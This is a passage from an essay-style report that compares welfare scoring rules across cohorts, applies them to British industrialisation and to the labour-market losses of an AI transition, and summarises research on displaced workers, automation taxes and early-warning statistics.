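A strict floor also brings back Arrow's problem, since lifting one person above it would justify any welfare loss to people who stay above it. Softer rules avoid this by giving hardship a large but limited weight. Sakamoto combines average welfare with the total shortfall of everyone below a threshold. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long combine the discounted sum with the level of the worst-off generation.

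Weights that fall steadily with rank work less well. In Sakamoto's example, if each person counts about 1 per cent less than the person ranked just below them, a population of a million people who all have 100 scores better than a population of the same size where one person has 90, 999 have 100, and the other 999,000 have 300.

### The rules applied to one example

In this invented example, a technology affects six cohorts of equal size, 25 years apart. Without it, every cohort would have a welfare of 100. A government can let the technology spread quickly or gradually.

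| Cohort | Fast | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 98 |
| 3 | 115 | 112 |
| 4 | 180 | 140 |
| 5 | 250 | 200 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 |

| Rule | Fast | Gradual | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state (Cohort 6) | 250 | 250 | Tie |
| Sum (η = 0) | 967 | 900 | Fast |
| Geometric mean (η = 1) | 145.6 | 140.5 | Fast |
| Harmonic mean (η = 2) | 131.5 | 132.5 | Gradual |
| Sum, with each cohort counting half as much as the one before | 206.7 | 214.8 | Gradual |
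| Lowest cohort | 80 | 98 | Gradual |
| Largest loss compared with no technology | 20 | 2 | Gradual |
| Largest loss compared with the other path | 18 | 50 | Fast |

The two paths tie on the end state because both reach 250. If the assessor had chosen Cohort 5 as the end, the fast path would have won by 50.

The simple sum favours the fast path over the gradual one, because Cohorts 3, 4 and 5 gain a total of 93 and Cohorts 1 and 2 lose a total of 26. The geometric mean, which counts equal percentage changes equally, also favours the fast path. Cohort 2 is 18 per cent worse off, but Cohorts 4 and 5 are 29 and 25 per cent better off.

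The harmonic mean gives so much priority to low levels that the losses of Cohorts 1 and 2 outweigh the later gains. The result changes at an η of about 1.8, which is above the starting range of 1 to 1.5 suggested earlier, so someone with ordinary views about inequality would choose the fast path on these averages.

Discounting also favours the gradual path, but because Cohorts 1 and 2 come first, not because they are poor. Giving each cohort half the weight of the one before is equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.8 per cent a year, and the gradual path wins at any rate above about 1.8 per cent. If the hardship had fallen on Cohort 5, discounting would have given it little weight.

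The two largest-loss rows give different results because they measure losses against different baselines. On the gradual path, nobody loses more than 2 compared with having no technology, but Cohort 5 misses out on 50 compared with the fast path. It seems odd to call Cohort 5 the worst off when its members have twice what they would have had without the technology. A complaint model gives their loss less weight because they are well off, but at an η of 1 it still ranks the fast path higher. Cohort 2 has the strongest complaint only if η is above about 1.4.

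### A tenth of Cohort 2

So far, everyone in a cohort has had the same welfare. Now suppose that a tenth of Cohort 2 work in an exposed trade.

| Cohort 2 | Fast | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tenth | 26 | 62 |
| Everyone else | 86 | 102 |
| Average | 80 | 98 |

The averages haven't changed, so the end states and simple sums haven't either. But the lowest level on the fast path is now 26 instead of 80, and the largest loss compared with no technology is 74 instead of 20. The gradual path also looks worse, because some people in Cohort 2 lose 38 while most of their contemporaries gain slightly, a loss that was hidden in the cohort's average.

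At an η of 1, the strongest complaint now belongs to the exposed tenth, who have 58 per cent less on the fast path than on the gradual one, so the complaint model now ranks the gradual path first. The path score changes less. The fast path still scores higher there, by 144.4 to 140.2, but the η at which the gradual path overtakes it falls from about 1.8 to just under 1.5, which is within the range that people with ordinary views might choose. An assessor who had only cohort averages would have been confident that the fast path was better, when the two are close to a tie.

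A combined rule can show how much priority for the worst off would change the answer. One such rule, in the spirit of Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, takes a weighted average of everyone's mean welfare and the lowest welfare level. If we use cohort averages, the gradual path wins when the lowest level gets more than 38 per cent of the weight. If we count the exposed tenth separately, the threshold falls to 24 per cent.

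A soft floor at 70 gives a different result. The exposed tenth are 44 short of it on the fast path and 8 short on the gradual one, but they are only one in sixty of all the people in the example. For the gradual path to score higher on the simple sum, each unit of shortfall needs an extra weight of about 19 times that of an ordinary unit. Some readers will find that weight reasonable for hunger but excessive for a fall in status.

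The government may also be able to change the fast path. If everyone in Cohort 2 outside the exposed tenth gave up 4 to those in it, the givers would have 82 each and the exposed tenth would have 62 each, the same as on the gradual path. The fast path would then score higher at any η up to about 1.9, assuming the transfer cost nothing to run. Sakamoto similarly argues that under free trade, a government can avoid choosing between the many and the few by sharing the gains and helping displaced workers move to growing industries.

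### Britain under each rule

End-state scoring, with 1870 as the date, counts industrialisation as a success for British workers.

Gallardo-Albarrán's growth rates for average welfare allow a rough path score against the conditions of 1760. If welfare fell by 0.3 per cent a year until 1800 and then rose by 0.7 per cent a year, it was back at its 1760 level by about 1817. Without discounting, later gains had offset all the losses by about 1847. If growth continued at the same rate, the gains up to 1870 also outweigh the losses at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but not at rates above about 2 per cent. Faster improvement after 1850, which Gallardo-Albarrán thinks likely, would raise that limit a little, as would counting the larger population of the later years. If welfare didn't fall before 1800, which is also possible, there are no early losses to offset.

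British industrialisation scores better under maximin than the rule's reputation suggests. If the population would have boomed anyway, the poorest labourers would probably have been even poorer without factories.

Largest-loss scoring gives the opposite answer, because hand spinners who found no other work clearly lost from machines. The weavers are a less clear example, since machine-made yarn had created many of their jobs. But a world without machines has no losses by definition, so every technology that harms anyone fails this test. The test is more useful for comparing rollouts.

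The table below covers only people in Britain. The better governed transition has the same machines but adds relief for displaced trades and earlier investment in sewers.

| Rule | Compared with no machines | Compared with a better governed transition |
|---|---|---|
| End state in 1870 | Better | Similar or somewhat worse |
| Whole path, low discount rate | Probably better | Worse |
| Whole path, high discount rate | Uncertain | Probably worse |
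| Lowest level | Probably better | Worse |
| Largest loss | Worse | Worse |
| Strongest complaint | Uncertain | Worse |

Whether industrialisation was better than no industrialisation depends on the scoring rule, but under every rule Britain could have managed it better, unless paying for relief and sewers would have cut investment enough to lower wages noticeably by 1870. The size of that effect is uncertain, but taxing landlords would have limited it, because they saved a smaller share of their income than capitalists did. End-state scoring gives the least support to the view that Britain could have done better, because it counts the sewers only for the people still benefiting in 1870 and ignores most of what relief would have done for the weavers.

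Including the enslaved people who grew the cotton changes the worst-off scores most. Their complaint against any policy that prolonged slavery was stronger than the weavers' complaint against the power loom. The end-state score depends on the end date. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, so an assessor who chooses 1870 counts only the damage from slavery that remained by then.

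## Estimating the losses of an AI transition while it is under way

Anyone assessing AI in 2026 has to estimate losses that may not have happened yet, without the kind of earnings records that historians have for the handloom weavers of 1820. Studies of people who lost their jobs for other reasons provide good measurements of what one worker stands to lose. Economists have built models that turn such losses into totals for faster and slower rollouts, but those totals depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

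### What one displaced worker loses

The standard estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which used official records of quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986 for 5 per cent of Pennsylvania's workers. It looked at people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from its peak. A firm shrinking that fast lays off good workers as well as bad ones. The study compared these people with similar workers who kept their jobs.

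Six years after leaving, the displaced workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25 per cent of their old pay. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. If such a loss lasted from age 40 to 65, it would equal about four years' pay at a discount rate of 4 per cent. The workers' pay had started to fall about three years before they left, so using only their final year as the baseline would have made the estimated loss almost 50 per cent smaller.

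Even the 25 per cent figure leaves out some of the people who fared worst, because Jacobson and colleagues included only people who earned some wages in every calendar year. That excludes displaced workers who left the labour force and did not return. About 20 per cent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned wages in Pennsylvania again, although some of them had retired, moved away or started businesses.

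Later studies found similar losses in other states, so the result isn't limited to the steel towns of the 1980s. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. These workers' earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. Leaving an employer that paid unusually well explained only 17 per cent of the loss.

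How much of this applies to AI depends on where displaced workers go next. In Pennsylvania, displaced workers who changed sector lost far more than those who found work like their old job.

| New job | Loss for former manufacturing workers | Loss for other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 20% | 18% |
| Different industry, same sector | 18% | 22% |
| Other sector | 38% | 34% |

When a factory closes, other factories still need the same skills. If AI takes over an occupation everywhere, more people will have to make the expensive move into work that needs different skills. But AI mostly threatens office work, where the Pennsylvania losses were smaller. Five years on, workers from finance and services were losing about $2,530 a year, compared with $11,200 for workers from primary metals. A booming economy would also help, but Jacobson and colleagues estimate that average losses would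 have fallen by only 30 per cent if all of Pennsylvania had had a job market as strong as Philadelphia's.

### Deaths after job loss

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania pay records to deaths up to 2006. Among long-serving men, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. The excess then shrank, but after twenty years it was still 10 to 15 per cent. If that excess lasted indefinitely, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The effect was small for men who lost their jobs near retirement age.

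Firms might lay off their sickest workers first, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss harmed nobody. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore also compared whole firms, counting both the workers who stayed and those who left, and found consistent results. Men with larger pay losses also had larger increases in mortality. The fall in average earnings could account for 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run effect on mortality, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 per cent.

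These deaths add noticeably to the welfare loss from lost pay. Suppose a 40-year-old with 38 years left to live loses 1.25 of them. That is as bad as losing about 9 per cent of consumption if a year of life is worth three years' consumption, and about 5 per cent if it is worth one and a half.

European studies of job loss and mortality have had mixed results. Sullivan and von Wachter report that a Swedish study found extra deaths among men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while a Finnish study found none. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* estimates that a sudden firm closure raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. Americans often lose health insurance along with a job, and their pay usually falls further than Europeans' does. The same AI layoffs could therefore cause more deaths in one country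 than in another.

### People who never get the job

All these studies cover people who already had jobs. The closest evidence on young people whom firms never hire comes from those who started work when jobs were scarce. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites work by Paul Oyer and Jaime Arellano-Bover showing that a weak job market can push beginners towards different first employers, with lasting effects on their pay and skills. Graduates do better once a recession ends, but if AI permanently replaces beginners' work, every later cohort could face the same problem.

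Ide's own model shows how this could happen even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. Beginners learn by working beside experts, and they pay for the training by accepting low wages. When machines take over some beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners. The other beginners go to less skilled experts, who can now afford to hire them. Output rises at once, but these beginners learn less and later teach less to others. They can't pay the best experts to train them instead, because wages don't fall below zero and banks don't lend against skills a person hasn't learned yet.

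In this model, automation can reduce later growth and even total welfare. The opposite happens if AI lets top experts run so many more projects that more beginners learn from them. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went.

### Places that did not recover

American towns hit by Chinese imports show what can happen when many people in one place lose their jobs at once. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* recounts that in many manufacturing towns, jobless workers stayed and stopped looking for work instead of moving to places with better jobs, as economists had expected. Health, crime and family life in those towns got worse.

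Economists dispute the national total of lost jobs. The Cato Institute notes that the best-known estimate is more than 2 million, but that several economists have found net gains. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, cites estimates by Feenstra, Ma and Xu that exports to the rest of the world created more jobs than Chinese imports destroyed, for a net gain of 379,000 between 1991 and 2011. These estimates give good reason to doubt that trade reduced total employment, but they don't show that the towns recovered. Cato itself considers the failure of local job markets to adjust the main finding of this research.

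Losses among workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports seem smaller than those in Pennsylvania. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that the exposed workers lost income equal to half of one year's pay between 1992 and 2007, or about 3 per cent a year. But this is an average over everyone in those industries, including people who kept their jobs. The average loss for all workers exposed to AI could be just as small even if those who lost their jobs lost a quarter of their pay.

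A closer precedent is the automation of routine office and factory work. Lehr and Restrepo cite a finding by Guido Matias Cortes that Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 per cent lower wages by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. Office workers exposed to AI often live in large cities with many employers, which should make it easier for them to change jobs, though less so if those employers are buying the same software.

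### A queue for new work

Losing a job does more harm when many other people are looking for work at the same time. *Too fast to adjust*, a working paper by Levy Yeyati (2026), estimates how much more. It assumes that AI will eventually automate 35 per cent of labour tasks, however fast firms adopt it, and that a tenth of this has already happened. The speed of adoption therefore affects only when the remaining job losses, equivalent to 31.5 per cent of the workforce, occur.

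Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far, the share of the workforce displaced each year is 0.35 × κ × *a* × (1 − *a*), where κ is the speed of adoption. Annual displacement is highest when adoption is half complete.

| | Slow adoption (κ = 0.3) | Fast adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 per cent adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
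| Workforce displaced in the peak year | 2.6% | 8.75% |

Displaced workers need places on courses, instructors, credentials and help with moving, all of which are limited. In the model, the number who find new work each year is *Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)), where *U* is the number still in the queue and *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year. When the queue is short, people take about ten months on average to find new work, a figure Levy Yeyati derives from American training records. The main scenario sets *Z* at 2.6 per cent of the workforce, the same as peak displacement under slow adoption.

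In a country with 100 million workers, the formula gives these results if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up:

| People in the queue | People finding new work each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 year |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5 million to 10 million hardly raises the number who get through, so the wait nearly doubles.

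But workers in the model occasionally get an opportunity to give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. They take it if it is worth more than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when waits are long or when a rush of retrained people into the same jobs lowers the pay there.

Levy Yeyati chose the parameters so that about 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good under slow adoption. That rate comes from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced Americans, in which it was 4 per cent for people under 35 and 18 per cent for those 55 and over. This figure is only a rough guide to permanent exit, because the survey recorded who was out of the labour force that month, and some of them may have gone back to work since. To set how strongly people respond to worse prospects, Levy Yeyati used studies of unemployment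 benefits, which found that slightly fewer of the long-term unemployed stopped looking for work when they could claim for ten more weeks.

Cutting the adoption period from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave work for good from 8.0 to 26.0 per cent. In the country of 100 million workers, that is about 8.2 million people instead of 2.5 million, although AI ends up doing the same work in both cases. With half as much capacity, the same cut raises the share from 24.4 to 45.3 per cent.

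### Whether the gains cover the losses

Fast adoption also brings the productivity gain sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the gain at full adoption must be for its earlier arrival to offset the extra losses. For market output, the gain must be 12.0 per cent. About 8.1 points of that offset the lost production of people who leave, and 3.8 offset the time people spend in the queue.

The welfare threshold is lower, at 7.2 per cent, because people who have left work can enjoy their time or use it to care for others. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 per cent of the production lost but assigns no value to time in the queue, so only the first part falls, from 8.1 points to 3.4.

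| Most people who can find new work each year, as a share of the workforce | Gain needed for welfare | Gain needed for market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (main scenario) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again in the last row because slow adoption is also more harmful there. Capacity is so scarce that many people leave even when adoption is slow, so speeding it up does less additional harm.

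Levy Yeyati compares the thresholds with three possible productivity gains. The lowest, 1.4 per cent, is based on reported working hours and is too small to justify fast adoption at any capacity in the table. The other two, 4.07 and 9.37 per cent, come from a 2024 OECD study. A gain of 4.07 per cent meets only the welfare threshold, and only with twice the main scenario's capacity. A gain of 9.37 per cent meets the welfare threshold in every row of the table, but meets the market output threshold only in the first.

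AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, so the gain could be larger than the OECD expected. But more capable systems will probably automate more work too. If AI eventually does 45 per cent of tasks instead of 35, the welfare threshold rises to 9.9 per cent. Raising the OECD's figures in proportion gives about 5.2 and 12.0 per cent, so still only the higher figure exceeds the threshold.

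The welfare threshold depends heavily on the value given to time out of work. The 58 per cent comes from an experiment that offered unemployed job applicants different combinations of pay and hours. At 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 9.5 per cent, just above the OECD's higher figure. At 72 per cent, it falls to 6.1 per cent. An assessor who gives no value to unwanted free time should use the output threshold of 12.0 per cent, which none of the three gains reaches. The right value probably differs between someone who was glad to retire at 62 and someone who gave up at 45 after two years of searching, but the calculation uses the same value for both.

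It also gives no extra weight to losses borne by worse-off people. If the gains go to other people, even 9.37 per cent is too little when a dollar lost by a displaced worker counts for more than about $1.30 gained by someone else. At an η of 1, that happens when the losers consume less than about three-quarters as much as the winners.

### Harm to other people in the queue

Each displaced worker makes the queue longer for everyone else. Under slow adoption, displacing one more person at the peak causes a total loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the other 1.29 fall on other people in the queue, who wait longer or give up. A company that fully compensated the worker for the transition would leave more than half of the loss uncompensated.

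Displacing a person at the peak would cost others 1.29 years of earnings, while displacing the same person five years later would cost them 0.46. Discounting explains a small part of this fall, but most of it comes from the shorter queue. A company can therefore profit from automating at the peak even when society would be better off if it waited. Doubling capacity would also reduce the loss to others at the peak, to 0.31 years.

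Nobody knows the economy's real capacity to move displaced workers into new work. The main scenario assumes that about 4.5 million people a year could find new work in an American labour force of about 170 million. That is 120 times the 37,119 displaced workers who received training through the main American federal programme in the year to June 2025. Most people change jobs without a government course, so the scenario could still be realistic. If capacity grew by 5 per cent a year, the welfare threshold would fall to 6.5 per cent. But Levy Yeyati had to assume the figures behind these thresholds, so an assessor should treat the 7.2 per cent as an example of the method rather than a target for policy.

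The calculation makes fast adoption look better than it would be because it leaves out early deaths and the value of skills that were useful only in the old job, losses that fast adoption brings forward. It also assumes that the same number of people lose their work at either speed, although over fifteen years many older workers would retire before AI reached their jobs. One error makes fast adoption look worse: someone who gives up looking for work after a long wait is counted as losing as many future years of earnings as someone who gives up at once.

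### Other reasons to slow automation

Levy Yeyati's argument depends on crowding, but Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation even without it. Displaced workers can expect their pay to recover partly and would like to borrow until it does, but lenders are wary of people between jobs. Money in the first few years is therefore worth more to these workers than to the companies that replaced them, and companies automate too quickly because they plan investment using market interest rates, which don't reflect that difference.

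In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 per cent, reaches 7 per cent after a decade and disappears by about year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of consumption, while other current workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent and doesn't depend on any preference for equality. The estimate is sensitive to the details of the model, since Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the gain at 4 per cent in an earlier version.

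Lehr and Restrepo also favour temporary taxes, which spread the losses of unlucky workers over a longer period. They estimate that automation reduced the welfare of Americans in routine jobs by 1 to 3 per cent. A tax of 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out, would have prevented the loss. But they find no gain from slower technological progress itself, even when there is no tax.

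Two tasks that each cost $85 when a person does them show the difference between taxing AI and delaying it. AI can do one for $80 and the other for $20. A 10 per cent tax raises these costs to $88 and $22, so the company keeps a person on the first task and automates the second. Society gives up a saving of only $5. Delaying the technology would give up the $65 saving as well. A limit on developing new AI models is closer to a delay than to a tax, so Lehr and Restrepo's results don't support it as a way to protect workers. People who propose such limits usually want to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, a risk these economic models leave out.

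Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, that older workers chose their occupations long ago and can't easily retrain, while young people can still choose work that robots complement. A robot tax supports the pay of older workers in routine jobs, but if it lasted it would also encourage young people to take those jobs. The best tax they find is 7 per cent in the first decade, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third, and zero once the older workers have retired.

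These studies give very different estimates of how fast people can move. Without crowding, Levy Yeyati's displaced workers need ten months. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 per cent of routine workers moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after 26 years. The two figures measure different things, since people who complete a training course are not typical of everyone in a declining occupation. But if the slower figure is closer to the truth for AI, ten extra years would let only about a quarter of the affected workers move, and most of the others would need money more than time.

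### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that too much automation can hurt companies as well as workers. Displaced workers are also customers, and a company that replaces its staff bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in spending.

Suppose an industry has seven companies, a worker costs 100, and AI can do the same work for 30. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay from other sources, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each replaced worker reduces the industry's sales by 35. The company that replaces the worker saves 70 and loses only 5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other 30. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's figures for how hard it is to automate each further task, every company replaces 65 per cent of its workers. If all seven stopped at 35 per cent, their profits would rise by 6.1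 per cent of the original wage bill instead of 1.6 per cent.

Each company earns more by automating, regardless of what the others do, so foreseeing the problem doesn't help. A tax of 30 per replaced worker would help, because it charges the company for the sales its rivals lose. A basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't help, because neither changes what a company saves by replacing one more worker.

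The example shows that companies' own interests may not stop them from automating too much, but it is weak evidence that AI will cause a slump. In the basic model, AI makes production cheaper without increasing output, and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and still find too much automation. They don't include a central bank, which could cut interest rates if spending fell generally. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and companies automate too little. The Pennsylvania evidence makes finding a better-paid job unlikely for people who have spent years with one employer.

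Banerjee and Wang reply that a permanent tax may be unnecessary, because in their model full teams can last once most firms have them. A temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams could return most firms to full teams and then end.

### The case against slowing down

Even the models that favour slowing down find only small gains from doing so, and other policies could achieve some of the same benefits. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the capacity for retraining and job placement lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per affected worker would help those workers as much as the tax in their model does. In total, the supplements would cost far more than the United States has budgeted for workers displaced by trade, but the money would go directly to the people who lost out, without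 slowing the technology's spread.

A tax on automation would also be hard to design. Levy Yeyati cites evidence from France that companies adopting AI increased employment on average, though the effect depended on how they used it. The same program can replace one accountant and help another serve more clients, and a tax office would struggle to tell which had happened. If one country taxed the replacement of its workers, some companies might buy the service from abroad instead.

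Delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment. Levy Yeyati measures the benefits of speed only as higher productivity, so better medicine counts only to the extent that it raises output. Including the benefits of speed in full would lower the thresholds, perhaps by a lot.

These are good arguments against slowing all uses of AI and for expanding support before the peak. They are weaker where the support doesn't exist. A government that opposes slowing down because wage supplements would be better, but then doesn't pay them, leaves displaced workers with the full loss.

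### If AI can do most work

All the models that recommend temporary measures assume that displaced people can move into other work. In Levy Yeyati's model, workers retrain for jobs that AI does not take over, and each is displaced only once. If AI became able to do those jobs while people were still training for them, many would finish a course and have to queue for another. Expanding courses would then waste money, and more people would give up at any given speed of adoption.

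In the 2019 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that a robot tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial. Once machines do all the routine work, there are no routine wages left for a tax to protect.

The gains would also be far larger than 9.37 per cent. If AI doubled output, the cost of retraining would hardly affect the total, and simply adding up gains and losses would favour a faster transition. But people without work would share in that output only through taxes, benefits or ownership of the companies. Slowing down could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to set up a way to share the output while workers still had the bargaining power to demand it. None of these models includes that benefit.

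Studies of job loss would become less reliable too, because they measure displaced workers against people who kept their jobs. In Pennsylvania, people who stayed at the shrinking firms also lost some pay, and using them as the comparison group made the estimated loss about 20 per cent smaller. If AI pushed down pay across the whole economy, displaced workers might be only slightly worse off than everyone else, and these studies would show a small loss when the real one was very large.

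## Designing indicators that reveal losses early

Handloom weavers told Parliament about their losses within a few years of the first pay cuts. MPs could not check how typical those losses were or track what happened to the weavers, because the government collected almost no figures on pay and none on deaths by occupation. People assessing AI deployment can avoid this problem only if someone starts collecting the right figures before the losses are obvious.

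### What Britons could have known

The first census, in 1801, counted the people in each parish and sorted them into three groups: agriculture; trade, manufacture and handicraft; and everyone else. A weaver and the merchant who sold his cloth belonged to the same group. The census did not record each person's name, age and occupation until 1841, and by then the number of handloom weavers was already falling.

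Parliament learned more from witnesses. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a man from Bolton testified in 1808 that the town's leading manufacturers generally wanted a minimum wage too, so MPs didn't have to rely on the weavers' word. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration described the change from hand looms to power looms as "still in gradual but certain progress", in a report later reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*. The Commons later heard that one weaver's weekly pay had fallen from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5 shillings and 6 pence in 1834, although he worked two hours a day longer (Hansard).

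Such testimony couldn't show how many people had left the trade or how they lived afterwards. But it was good enough to act on, and better statistics probably wouldn't have persuaded MPs who thought any minimum wage would be ruinous.

Ignorance was a bigger part of the problem with deaths. *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* recounts that London's parish clerks had compiled weekly lists of deaths since 1603, originally to warn of plague early. The new industrial towns had nothing as good. Davenport quotes a historian who called the century before 1850 "a dark age of urban demography". The Victorian Web adds that people used to epidemics would have had trouble noticing a slight rise in the death rate among the usual swings.

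Civil registration began in 1837, and the *First Annual Report of the Registrar-General* appeared in 1839. William Farr's first life tables, published in 1843, put life expectancy in England at 41 years.

Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the Poor Law Commission, wanted to show that filth was killing the poor. *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) describes how he asked the registration office in August 1840 for deaths by social class. The office didn't record class, so he collected details of more than 25,000 deaths, mostly from local informants. In his 1842 report, the average age at death was 17 for labourers in Manchester and 52 for gentry in rural Rutland.

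Farr and other statisticians objected that the average age at death depends on how many young people live in a place. Suppose that in each of two towns, 50 of every 1,000 children die each year, at an average age of 2, and 15 of every 1,000 adults die, at an average age of 50.

| | Town with many children | Town with few children |
|---|---|---|
| Children per 1,000 people | 300 | 150 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 25.5 | 20.3 |
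| Average age at death | 22 | 32 |

The towns are equally dangerous at every age, but one looks ten years worse. A life table avoids this error by calculating the risk of death at each age separately. The mistake still appears in *Public Health*, a page on the history website The Peel Web. The page introduces Chadwick's averages with the statement that life expectancy fell, although figures for a single year can't show a fall.

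Chadwick had few alternatives. Until 1843 Farr himself estimated life expectancy by dividing the population by the number of deaths, which works only if the population's size and age mix stay the same. Farr's life tables covered places rather than classes. In July 1844 a reviewer complained that nobody could use *The Fourth Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* or its successor to separate the deaths of colliers from those of factory workers, who lived side by side. According to Hanley, Farr's assistant Noel Humphreys admitted as late as 1887 that there was "practically no really trustworthy information" on death rates by class.

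### From measurement to sewers

Parliament eventually set a death rate that could trigger an inspection. Section 8 of the *Public Health Act 1848*, as given in the Irish Statute Book, let the new General Board of Health send an inspector to any place where annual deaths had averaged more than 23 per 1,000 people over at least seven years. A tenth of the local ratepayers could also petition for an inspection.

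The Act's seven-year average made sense for a small town, but the Act applied it to large cities too. In a town of 3,000 people with a true death rate of 23 per 1,000, chance would typically move a single year's rate by about 2.8 either way, but a seven-year average by only about 1. In a city of 200,000, chance would move a single year's rate by about 0.3. An epidemic could move it much further, but built-up Manchester averaged 35 per 1,000, so two or three years of records would have been enough to justify an inspection there.

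The threshold also didn't oblige anyone to act. Fee and Brown, in *The Public Health Act of 1848*, describe local health boards as compulsory above 23 deaths per 1,000. But the Act let the General Board send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit", and the Board rarely forced a town to set up a local board.

Most towns did not spend heavily on water and sewers until after 1867. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2019) estimates that such investment explains about 30 per cent of the fall in urban death rates, and perhaps as much as 60 per cent. If that is right, many people died because of the delay.

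| Loss | When it probably began | First usable evidence | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers' pay | Soon after 1800 | Parliamentary evidence, 1808 | None |
| Young children's deaths | 1830s | Registration reports, from 1839 | Water and sewers, mostly after 1867 |
| Children's growth | After 1825 | Historians' study of recruits, 1990 | Too late for any |

The army measured its recruits at the time, but nobody compiled the records into a national trend until all the recruits had died. Most of the pessimistic case relies on Feinstein's wage series, which was not published until 1998.

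Modern governments publish employment figures within weeks, but they could still respond too late. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) warns that by the time AI's effects appear in official statistics, states may have committed billions to training people in skills that AI has already displaced.

### What to collect

The figures on weavers' pay are averages for whoever was weaving in a given year. To learn what happened to the weavers of 1806, a historian would need to follow the same people to 1820, including those who left the trade. Governments can now track workers this way with tax or payroll records.

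Statisticians should assign people to exposed groups by the job they held before AI spread, and keep them in those groups when they change jobs. If exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 people and five people move from the exposed to the unexposed, a comparison of occupations shows 95 jobs against 105. That is a gap of ten, although only five people moved and nobody is out of work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, list this double counting among the ways a measured decline can exceed the real one.

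Assessors also need to split each exposed group by age cohort, because a 25-year-old and a 58-year-old in the same job face different losses. Payroll records leave out people whom firms never hire, so the count of young people has to start from lists of school and college leavers. Someone also has to link work records to health records. Otherwise the assessor, like Chadwick, will have records of deaths but no reliable way to tell whose they were.

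The delays in this table are rough, and assume a country with good records.

| Loss | British counterpart | Modern measure | Delay | Scoring rule it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Piece rates for weaving muslin at Bolton | Earnings of the same people, by earlier occupation and age | Weeks from payroll firms, six months or more from official records | Path; worst-off if split by group |
| Job finding | Displaced spinners who found weaving work, whom nobody counted | Share of jobless people and new graduates who find work within six months | Seven months or more | Path |
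| Persistent exit | Former weavers living on poor relief | Share of displaced workers outside the labour force two years later | Over two years | Worst-off and path |
| Health | Parish burials, then registered deaths | Medical treatment and deaths, linked to work history | Months for treatment, years for deaths | Path and worst-off |
| Bargaining power | Weavers' failure to hold their rates | Pay rises for people who change jobs; union coverage; labour's share of income | Months to a year, with later revisions | End state |

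Workers' bargaining power matters to the end state because it affects whether wages eventually catch up with output. Lasting exit from the workforce is among the worst losses, but it is also one of the slowest to measure because nobody can tell after three months whether a person has left work for good. A fall in the job-finding rate can give an earlier warning, since people who search for a long time are more likely to give up.

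### What early moves between jobs can reveal

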